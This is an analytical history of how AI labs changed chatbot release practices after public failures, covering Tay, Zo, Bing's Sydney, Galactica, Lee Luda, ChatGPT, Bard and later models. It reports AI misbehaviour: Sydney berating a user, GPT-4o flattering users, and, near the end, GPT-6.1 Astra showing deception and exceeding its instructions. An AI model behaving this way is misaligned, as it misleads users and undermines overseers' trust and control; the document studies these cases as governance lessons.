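Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, appeared less than nine months after Tay. On 6 December 2016, eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016) judged the launch more cautious than that of Tay, which Microsoft had released on Twitter, Snapchat, GroupMe and the messaging app Kik. Zo started on Kik alone. A week after the article, Microsoft (2016) formally introduced Zo and said that Skype and Facebook Messenger would follow. Releasing Zo on one app before announcing it was close to the trial run that Nadella had wondered about in September.

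Zo eventually reached Twitter, but only through private messages, according to Wikipedia's *Zo (bot)*. This restriction may have mattered more than any filter. When a user got Tay to post something vile, everyone on Twitter could see it under Microsoft's name, whereas a user who got the same from Zo could only share a screenshot. Private messages shrink a bot's audience and make provoking it much less fun, even though they don't improve its behavior.

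Zo also avoided the subjects that had got Tay into trouble. In *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether Donald Trump was racist, and Zo replied that "that kinda language is just not a good look". It also turned down questions about Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter. When the reporter then let Zo choose the topic, it suggested discussing who had invented the first pickle. Zo also passed a test with a short video of Hitler, but only because it couldn't open the file.

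A chatbot that refuses to discuss a subject when users raise it can still bring up that subject itself. According to Wikipedia, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter in a conversation about healthcare that the "Quran was violent".

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft had stopped letting its bots learn directly from strangers. In a description that HardOCP reposted, Microsoft said that Zo "learns from human interactions" and had "strong checks and balances" against exploitation. That could mean that Zo changed while people talked to it, as Microsoft had said Tay would, but with better protection. It could also mean that engineers reviewed the conversations and retrained the bot later. Only in the second case would Microsoft have abandoned the approach it had described for Tay.

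Even so, Zo is the best evidence that Tay changed what Microsoft did, because the changes came within the year and dealt with the faults that had embarrassed the company. The rival explanations are also weak for 2016, because GPT-2 was more than two years away and no law required a chatbot to avoid politics. The main doubt is that Microsoft built Zo on the technology behind XiaoIce and its Japanese bot Rinna, so some of Zo's caution may have come from there. Microsoft's spokeswoman told Bloomberg only that the company was experimenting "through our continued learning".

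### Rules for bots

In November 2018 Microsoft published ten guidelines for people who build chatbots. Lili Cheng, the vice president in charge of conversational AI, introduced them in a post (Microsoft, 2018) and said they drew on lessons from Comic Chat, a graphical chat program of the 1990s, and more recently from the assistant Cortana and Zo. She didn't mention Tay, but if Zo's restrictions were a response to Tay, then Tay indirectly influenced any guideline that draws on Zo. As an example, Cheng said a bot that takes pizza orders should avoid race, gender, religion and politics, much as Zo did.

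Microsoft's training material *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* warns that people will exploit any system that can be exploited. It treats open-ended conversation as "high-risk" because such conversation takes a lot of preparation and monitoring. Tay would clearly have counted as high-risk, and so would the search engine Microsoft launched in 2023, which chats about anything.

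The guidelines were voluntary for everyone else, but Cheng said that Microsoft followed them. She called them a work in progress. In March 2020, CCS Insight's *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI* reported from an event in Brussels that Natasha Crampton had called Microsoft's experiences with Tay, and with facial recognition that failed on some skin tones, "instrumental" in shaping its governance policies. Its analyst presented the bot guidelines and Microsoft's notices about the limits of facial recognition as results of those experiences.

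Crampton's remark deserves more weight than what Scott and Bird said in 2023, because she made it three years before Microsoft had a new chatbot to promote and was talking about policies her own office was writing. But she named two failures together, so we can't tell how much Tay contributed. The link between her remark and the guidelines is the analyst's inference.

### The committee and the office

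Tay could have led to Aether, Microsoft's internal ethics committee, only if Tay came first, and Microsoft has given two dates for the committee's founding. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, from 2020, says 2016, while a later Microsoft account says 2017. Eric Horvitz, who chaired the committee, writes in *Aether Committee* that he and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, but he calls 2017 its first year. Perhaps they agreed on it in 2016 and it started work the year after. The month matters too, because Tay ran in March 2016, and a committee already planned in January or February can't have been a reaction to it.

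Sources disagree even more about when Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which sets binding rules. ITPro gives 2018 and Horvitz gives 2019, while CCS Insight reports that Microsoft unveiled it in January 2020. Crampton had run it since July 2019, which makes Horvitz's date the most plausible. By then, more than three years had passed since Tay, and facial recognition had become the bigger controversy.

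What these bodies did is more informative than when they began. In 2017 an Aether working group proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, which must go through a special review before launch. Horvitz lists three grounds for review: a significant probability that the system will

- cause serious physical or psychological injury
- affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, housing or a job
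- restrict someone's human rights.

These criteria suit facial recognition and loan decisions very well. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted to run real-time facial recognition on officers' cameras, and it reviewed more than two hundred cases between July 2019 and January 2021, according to Microsoft (2021). The criteria suit Tay less well, because a joking bot for young adults doesn't make decisions like who gets a mortgage. The list of human rights includes dignity and freedom from discrimination, so a reviewer could have stopped Tay on those grounds, but only after foreseeing what users would do with it, which Lee admitted his team had not done.

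Microsoft's 2021 account of the programme, written for customers, doesn't mention Tay either. Microsoft says it borrowed the structure from how it already handled privacy, security and accessibility, and that it learned from the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, to build rules into engineering tools. Most of the specific lessons come from facial recognition. The nearest thing to Tay is a mention of "galvanizing moments", such as dealing with a customer's report that an AI system was behaving unacceptably. Microsoft had an obvious reason to leave its worst chatbot out of a document for customers, but the sources it does name (security practice, law and another scandal) fit the rival explanations better than an explanation based on Tay.

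The same document supports what Bird later admitted. Microsoft circulated the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019 and tested it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Some found it too open-ended and asked for concrete requirements, so Microsoft was previewing a second version by January 2021. By the end of 2020, more than 145,000 employees had taken a course that covered the standard. Microsoft had certainly changed its written rules by then, whatever the reason.

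One Microsoft page does connect Tay to particular safeguards. *Prepare for the implications of responsible AI*, part of a training course, describes what happened to Tay and then says the company developed "advanced content filters" and introduced "supervisors" for systems that learn automatically, to prepare for attacks on the data that systems learn from. It adds that Bing Chat builds on these insights. This is more specific than anything Microsoft's executives said in 2023, but the page gives no dates and doesn't explain whether the supervisors are people or programs. Microsoft also wrote it after Bing Chat had launched, when it was convenient to present Tay as the start of this work.

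### Bing Chat before its launch

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of its search engine Bing that could hold a conversation. It used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes far more preparation than Lee described for Tay. From late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model without safeguards, trying to get harmful answers out of it. A team from several disciplines then red-teamed Bing itself in repeated rounds, while other testers looked for ordinary faults.

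Microsoft also automated some of its measurements. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a program played the user in these conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that linguists normally use. Microsoft refined the guidelines until GPT-4 mostly agreed with human labellers. The company could then measure how often harmful content got through, and repeat the measurement whenever it changed the product.

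Separately, a group that Aether assembled studied GPT-4 months before its general release and advised the product teams, according to Horvitz. Through this group, Aether, which may exist because of Tay, examined the model used in the next big chatbot.

Access was also narrower. People had to join a waitlist and sign in with a Microsoft account, which let the company identify and block abusers, and children's accounts couldn't get in. The design also ruled out the "corpus attack" that Nadella had described in 2016, at least within the chat. With each message, the model received the recent conversation, Microsoft's instructions and some search results. A hostile user could provoke bad replies in one conversation, but the next person started with a clean one.

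By the standard Nadella's remarks had set, Microsoft had learned from Tay. Strangers couldn't corrupt the new bot for everyone, and a limited audience tried it first. The new bot still made headlines within days, when it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married.

### Five turns

About a week after the launch, Microsoft published its first explanation, *The new Bing & Edge*. It reported that 71 percent of users had given Bing's AI answers a thumbs up, but that after 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that didn't suit its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering in a long chat, and because it tended to match the user's tone.

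A few days later, in a second post also called *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited all users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply, and after the fifth, users had to clear the conversation and start again.

Microsoft's five-question limit was a blunt remedy that left the model unchanged and prevented the longer conversations in which the fault appeared. Microsoft had estimated that the trouble began at 15 questions, so the much lower limit suggests that it either didn't trust its estimate or wanted something certain to work at once. It could act so fast because Bing Chat ran on Microsoft's own servers.

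Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six per conversation and 60 per day. By 25 March they were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Within about six weeks of the launch, people could again go past the point at which Microsoft had first seen problems. Microsoft may have improved the model enough by then. It may also have decided that some odd conversations were acceptable in a product people liked.

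Microsoft said only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, which helps explain how so much testing could miss the fault. If a hundred thousand people each had one conversation, about a thousand would be that long, more than most test teams would ever hold. Microsoft could have tested long conversations on purpose, but it evidently didn't expect people to want them. In its report on the first week, it listed "social entertainment" among the uses it "didn't fully envision".

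It is strange that Microsoft overlooked this, because Tay, Zo and XiaoIce were social chatbots that people used for little besides chatting. Microsoft remembered Tay as a story about attackers, and it had prepared for attackers. The search engine's developers seem not to have learned that people will also chat with a chatbot for fun and for hours, or they thought the lesson didn't apply to them.

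### The complaint from India

Outsiders had used the bot before the February preview. A Microsoft spokesperson told Matsakis (2023), for *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020. Sydney was the feature's code name.

On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that the bot had called them "irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to the thread three months later. The bot had argued with the user and fixated on an imaginary battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. When the user tried to give feedback, it answered, "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior." Willison thought the thread showed all the misbehaviour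 that had since made the news.

The person replying for Microsoft didn't understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Matsakis found that another user had written that the bot needed to go or be "fixed completely". After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, tweeted that nobody had complained of such behaviour in the year Sydney had been running in several markets. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints.

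Bloomberg reported instead that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix hostile answers that dated back to November. If that is right, somebody at Microsoft knew about the problem before the launch, and Parakhin either didn't know or had forgotten. But in the statement Bloomberg quoted, Microsoft said only that insights from the earlier tests had informed the new preview, not that anyone had read these complaints or changed the bot because of them. Parakhin's account is more believable because the admission was awkward for him.

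The more charitable reading is that the staged release worked. Microsoft let in a limited group, found a fault that its laboratory tests had missed, and dealt with it in about ten days without shutting the product down. Tay, by contrast, had been open to everyone, and Microsoft switched it off. Microsoft said the waitlist was meant to help it discover and reduce misuse "before broader release". In a *Wired* interview relayed by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, Nadella suggested that the bot's early trouble came from prompts that no laboratory could have supplied.

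The other interpretation is that the fault had already been found at an earlier stage and nobody acted on it. Microsoft had time to act on the complaint, but it was on a support forum, where the person who saw it had never heard of the product.

The importance of the Indian user's complaint depends on which model the user was talking to. Microsoft's spokespeople said that Sydney ran on "earlier models". If so, the developers could reasonably have expected a new and stronger model to behave differently, even if they had seen the complaint. But an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker* found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the companies' joint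 safety board. If the complaint came from that test, it described the model that Microsoft was about to launch.

Microsoft has said that the joint board did review GPT-4. This is consistent with the investigation, because the board could have reviewed the model after the Indian test. But the existence of a review board is poor evidence of how a company behaves, because the company can use the board and still bypass it when in a hurry.

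OpenAI also urged Microsoft to slow down, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. HKCERT adds that OpenAI worried the bot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers without more training. Nadella replied that Microsoft hadn't launched on the first day he saw the model, because it needed a "safety harness" first.

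The two readings fit different stages. The February preview did limit the damage, and Microsoft missed a warning from the Indian test. The second reading weakens the claim that Microsoft had learned more than the first does. It undercuts Nadella's defence, because some of what the public found out about Sydney in February was already on Microsoft's own website in November.

The table sets the three Microsoft bots side by side.

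| | Tay, March 2016 | Zo, December 2016 | Bing Chat, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone on Twitter and several other apps | One messaging app, later others; private messages on Twitter | Waitlist and Microsoft account |
| Learning from users | Yes, according to Microsoft | Yes, with unspecified checks | Within one conversation; engineers used feedback to change the product |
| Tests before launch | User studies and stress tests | None that Microsoft described | Red-teaming with OpenAI, stress tests, simulated conversations, an earlier trial in India |
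| Limits | Filters | Refused politics and other sensitive subjects | Filters, instructions to the model, and after ten days a cap on turns |
| Documents | An apology afterwards | A short announcement | A public account of risks and safeguards |
| Response to trouble | Offline within a day | Stayed online | Stayed online with tighter limits |

Every row of the table shows a change in practice between 2016 and 2023. Tay's failure probably explains much of the second column. It explains less of the third, because by then OpenAI had its own practice of testing models and using waitlists, and Microsoft was using OpenAI's model.

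Microsoft was also less open than it appears from the documents row. It didn't at first disclose that it had tested the bot in India, as Matsakis pointed out, so nobody outside the company could ask what the test had found.

### Meta after Galactica

Meta's releases look like a clear case of learning if we consider only those up to February 2023. Meta released Galactica with an open demo and weights that anyone could download. Three months later, it released Llama without a public demo and gave the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial work.

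The restriction failed almost immediately. In early March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, and anybody could then copy them. Microsoft could cap Bing's conversations overnight because it ran the servers, but Meta had no such control over the copied weights.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, this time offering the weights to nearly anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses. It also released a version trained for safer conversation and a responsible use guide, and its paper described red-teaming by more than 350 people. In less than a year, Meta had gone from a gated release (the largest BlenderBot 3) to an open one (Galactica), then back to gated and back to open.

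Meta's reversal suggests that it did not learn a lasting lesson about access from Galactica. LeCun had said that Meta gated Llama because people had been so hostile to Galactica, but whatever influence that reason had was gone in five months. Competition better explains the reversal, because OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers, and Meta could win over developers by giving its models away. The testing and the guide are better evidence that Meta learned from Galactica, since they match what Taylor said Galactica had lacked and what Pineau said Meta had learned to provide. But by mid-2023 OpenAI had published a long system card for GPT-4, and a serious competitor would have been expected to offer something similar even without Galactica.

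### Lee Luda's return

ScatterLab is the only one of these companies that had both a public scandal and an order from a regulator. Users had complained about hateful replies, while the Korean privacy commission objected to the way ScatterLab had used people's messages and to a reply database full of real messages. Because these complaints were about different faults, we can ask which of ScatterLab's later changes responded to users and which responded to the commission.

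ScatterLab brought Luda back in stages, with a closed test for selected users in January 2022, a wider one in March and a full launch that October. The company said it had pseudonymised its training data more thoroughly, and that Luda's replies now came from sentences generated by a model or written by its staff. It also added a system to detect abusive messages and act against users who kept sending them.

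ScatterLab's new reply database addresses almost every point the commission raised, and a firm that had just paid a penalty had little choice about that. The commission's points don't explain the abuse detection, since it had not examined why Luda said hateful things. The public failure better explains the abuse detection and the slow return, though a small company that had become known for careless AI would have needed to win back users and investors in any case. ScatterLab had also beta-tested the first Luda before launch, and hateful expressions had turned up in that test, so the firm needed to change what it did with the results.

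### OpenAI's flattering update

A later case is a useful comparison because the company published more about its mistake. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. Tay had lasted less than a day, but its fault was obvious to anyone who read its posts, while flattery is harder to notice, especially for the person receiving it.

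OpenAI's explanation, published in early May, was unusually detailed. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Once again, a bot had picked up a fault from its users, this time through training on many users' ratings rather than in live conversation. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and released the model.

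Here, too, people had noticed the fault before the full launch. OpenAI disclosed this itself, whereas outsiders found the Indian complaint about Bing. OpenAI also listed changes it would make to its rules. Problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the numbers looked good, testers' impressions would count for more, some users would be able to try updates early, and launch tests would check for flattery.

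The last of these promises is easy to check. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, has a section on flattery, and the main new model scored about a third as high as GPT-4o on the flattery test. The promise came before the change, described it precisely, and had a downside for OpenAI. No statement about Tay or Galactica met all three conditions. But the rule that would have stopped the April update is the one about testers' impressions, and a system card for a model that OpenAI released can't show whether anyone has used that rule.

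## Release practice across labs, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft, Meta, ScatterLab and OpenAI each did something different after a public chatbot failure, but the popular account is that such failures changed how AI labs in general release models. Testing that claim would require recording the same few facts about many releases, regardless of what the companies say they learned.

### Five questions for every release

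Social scientists use a coding sheet for this, a form with fixed questions that they fill in for every case. Five questions would cover most of release practice:

- Who outside the company could use the model first?
- How long did everyone else have to wait?
- Did the developer report red-teaming or other risk tests at launch?
- Did outsiders test the model beforehand?
- Did a model card or system card come out on launch day?

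If a developer doesn't mention red-teaming, the coder should write "none reported", since the developer may have done some without reporting it. A question mark is for cells where the evidence is incomplete. Ideally, two people fill in the sheet separately and compare their answers.

A release stage is useful only if someone has time to learn from it before the next one begins. Solaiman found no standard interval between stages, but thought serious research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

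### The launch of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a research preview and said it wanted to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses from users. OpenAI had built ChatGPT from a model that finished training early that year. Human trainers then wrote example conversations and ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind of reply they ranked highly.

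OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, gave different answers when users rephrased a question, and guessed what people meant instead of asking. It also said the chatbot would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. A filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content, though OpenAI expected it to miss some and to block some harmless text. OpenAI also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits, partly inspired by the rewards software companies pay for reports of security flaws.

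The post doesn't mention red-teaming, outside testers or a model card. It credits the safeguards to lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and doesn't mention Tay or Galactica. By the coding sheet, this was one of the least cautious launches of the period because everyone got access at once, with a list of limitations instead of a model card.

OpenAI described ChatGPT as the latest step in a series of deployments, and it had by then spent more than two years watching what customers did with GPT-3. If those years count as an earlier stage, ChatGPT had a long staged release. Tay and XiaoIce raise the same problem, so anyone classifying releases needs a rule for when an earlier product counts as a stage in a later one's release. The simplest rule is to count each product separately, which makes sense because a free chatbot for everyone attracts different users from a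 paid service for programmers.

According to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) reproduced, many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise that ChatGPT had launched. Others bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI soon announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users in five days.

The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022 and probably 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023, according to the American think tank ITIF (2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that UBS based its estimate on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb and called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

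ChatGPT's record for fastest growth is doubtful. Korzekwa concluded in *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023) that its growth was exceptional but slower than that of the mobile game Pokémon GO. He could trace the figure of a million users only to a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in promoting the product. Whether ChatGPT set the record hardly matters for release practice, because competitors believed it had and acted on that belief.

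### Google's response

Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, and hadn't released it to the public. Solaiman found that Google and its sister company DeepMind kept their systems fully closed more often than any other developer. In December 2022 an employee asked at a company meeting whether not releasing LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, which cited CNBC.

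Dean's answer is some evidence that public failures had made Google careful. A company that worries about its reputation has presumably noticed what happened to others, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica's demo weeks earlier. But he wasn't quoted naming any failure, and Google had other reasons to hesitate, including the risk that a chatbot might damage its very profitable search engine.

Google had also been embarrassed in 2015, when Google Photos labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Three years later, Google said it hadn't fixed the underlying technology and had instead removed all results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey", a lasting but very narrow response.

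ChatGPT had a much broader effect, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal. The investigation draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. By December 2022, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" and decided to accept more risk. Employees said the leaders thought the public would forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

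The same month, Jen Gennai, who was in charge of AI governance at Google, told the group that upheld the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise. Google scored products on several measures before launch. Child safety still had to reach 100 percent, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, meaning the reduction of bias, instead of 99.

Google then asked its employees to try Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed. In March, Gennai's reviewers judged that Bard wasn't ready, and she overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai said she had added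 risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

Some of these witnesses had grievances, and others at Google thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google's ethics staff had also lost influence well before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't explain all of their problems with Google's managers. More than a dozen employees said the decline began when Google pushed out two of the researchers behind model cards, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021.

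Even so, the evidence that ChatGPT affected Google is better than the evidence that any chatbot failure affected another company. Google made its decisions within weeks of ChatGPT's release, employees described particular rules and numbers, and nobody at Google stood to gain by inventing a lower standard for fairness. The "code red" was also explicitly a response to ChatGPT. Microsoft's statements about Tay and Meta's about Galactica were vaguer, later or more self-flattering.

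Google kept some of its caution. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised investors a public release "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). The following week, on 6 February 2023, he announced Bard, but opened it only to "trusted testers" and used a small version of LaMDA (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). A wrong answer in Google's promotional material then contributed to a one-day fall of nearly 8 percent in its parent company's shares, a loss of about $100 billion.

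On 21 March Google opened a waitlist for Bard in the United States and Britain (Liedtke, 2023, *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*). It kept Bard on a separate site from its search engine, added a button for checking answers, and limited the length of conversations. The limit is a plausible example of vicarious learning, because Microsoft had capped Bing's conversations a month earlier to deal with the same fault, though Google may also have wanted to save computing power.

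ChatGPT seems to have changed when Google released a chatbot and how good the chatbot had to be, but Google still gave people access in stages. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT launched, having kept LaMDA inside the company for years.

Anthropic had also held back a chatbot. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said Anthropic didn't release it for fear of starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety work, and called the decision "very commercially expensive". CSET, the Georgetown research centre, describes costly signals as a way to judge whether an organisation means what it says. Anthropic gave up a first-mover's advantage, so the delay deserves more weight than a statement of principle.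 Amodei's explanation is weaker evidence, because he gave it more than three years later and it makes his company look good. He also named competition as the danger, a concern that did not come from chatbot scandals.

Microsoft is a partial exception. It had started red-teaming its new Bing in late summer 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the project, although it may have affected the launch date. Across the industry, the evidence that ChatGPT's success changed release practice is still stronger than the evidence that any of the four failures did. At Google, that success mostly pushed the company to release earlier.

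### Ten releases on one sheet

The table below applies the five questions to ten releases. For 2025 it relies on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their leading models. The 2026 entry is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a 244-page system card on 7 April 2026 but didn't release the model to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The newsletter Universe of AI lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that got access, along with more than 40 others.

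| Release | First users | Wait for general access | Risk tests reported at launch | Outside testers | Card on launch day | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Everyone, for the smallest version | About nine months for the largest | None reported | Four partner groups, after the first stage | ? | OpenAI's posts, Shevlane |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Approved applicants | About 17 months | ? | ? | ? | OpenAI's posts |
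| Galactica, November 2022 | Everyone | None | None for the demo, by Taylor's account | None reported | ? | Taylor's comment |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Everyone | None | None reported | None reported | No, a list of limits | OpenAI |
| Bard, February 2023 | Testers chosen by Google | More than 43 days | Internal testing, no results | Yes, the chosen testers | None reported | Pichai, Liedtke |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Nearly anyone who accepted the licence | None | Yes, by more than 350 people | ? | A paper and a use guide | Meta's paper |
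| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | ? | ? | Yes | Yes, named | Risk results at launch | Wan and colleagues |
| Google's Gemini 2.5, 2025 | ? | ? | No results at launch | Not named | No risk results at launch | Wan and colleagues |
| Meta's Llama 4, 2025 | Anyone who downloaded it | None | No results at launch | Not named | No risk results at launch | Wan and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected partners | No general release planned | Yes | ? | Yes, 244 pages | University of Maryland, Universe of AI |

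Ten hand-picked releases can't establish a trend, but these cast doubt on the idea that labs steadily grew more cautious, since the later ones don't consistently have longer waits or fuller documents. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2, then opened ChatGPT, a much stronger model, to everyone on the first day. Meta described its red-teaming of Llama 2 in detail but reported no adequate results when it released Llama 4. The Llama entries differ partly because they were coded differently. Wan and colleagues looked for test results in Llama 4's case, while the Llama 2 entry counts a description of the testing.

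More powerful models don't consistently get tighter access. Solaiman's data up to 2022 suggested that they did, since most language models under six billion parameters were towards the open end of the scale. Mythos Preview fits that pattern, but Llama 4 doesn't, because Meta had commercial reasons to give its models away.

A sheet like this also leaves out every model that a company decided not to release, such as LaMDA before 2023 and the early Claude, even though withholding a model is the most cautious release practice. Outsiders usually learn of these decisions years later, if at all, so any count of releases will make labs look less careful than they were, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

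### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a much larger exercise of the same kind. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main foundation model, a general model such as GPT-4 on which people can build many products. The company gets a point for each question on which it has disclosed enough. The questions cover how the company built the model, what the model can do, what risks it carries, and how people use it.

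| Edition | Companies | How the researchers got the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Searched for public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers searched for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from the new procedure, which required companies to write a report. In those reports, companies published facts they had never published before, on 16.6 of the 100 questions on average. For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as in 2024 could easily have lost points. The scores alone therefore don't show that companies became more open in 2024 and more secretive in 2025.

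But part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, the startup AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The new questions also can't explain the whole decline because scores fell by such different amounts: two points for Amazon, six for Google, 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second-to-last in 2025.

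The scoring was fairly reliable. Two researchers judged every answer independently and agreed on 89.4 percent of them. But companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points, so a company that devotes staff to the index will do better than an equally open one that ignores it. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted, including Microsoft, which released Tay, didn't take part and got no score.

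Only a few of the 100 questions concern release practice, and on these the answers were mixed.

| Disclosure about the main model in 2025 | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| The stages of its release | 7 |
| The level of risk at which the company would hold a model back | 7 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at launch | 4 |
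| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |

The gap between 12 and 4 is the most informative. Nearly all companies test a model before launch and publish the results on launch day when those results help to sell it, which shows that they can. Wan and colleagues point out that results about risk can instead help someone to sue.

The four that did publish risk results at launch were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google wasn't among them, although its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) had described internal and external red-teaming, trusted testers, phased launches, and model cards for its most capable models. Google may well have done all the testing it described, but it hadn't promised to publish the results on launch day, and a model card that appears weeks later can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

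The index measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how long or how well they test. Its scores do suggest that companies disclose more when their customers ask for it. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which ask what they are buying. None had a scandal like Tay or Galactica, whereas Meta had two chatbot failures in 2022 and has since fallen to the bottom of its group. If public failures were the main reason companies document their models, the ranking should be closer to the reverse.

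Promises to governments have had an uneven effect. Most of the American companies in the index had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite found that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about this promise by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some because the researchers had asked.

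### What labs feared in 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from broad release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company thought releasing it would be irresponsible. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about GPT-2 in 2019, but the danger is better documented for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had seen its model find the flaws, whereas OpenAI was guessing about propaganda.

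On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

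Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive, and OpenAI did it while releasing models very quickly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised that bad behaviour could block a launch, and in this case it did. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults turned up in testing, however. The decision is harder when a model passes its tests but leaves the testers uneasy, as the GPT-4o update did.

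OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Without that report, outsiders might have known only that an expected launch had not happened.

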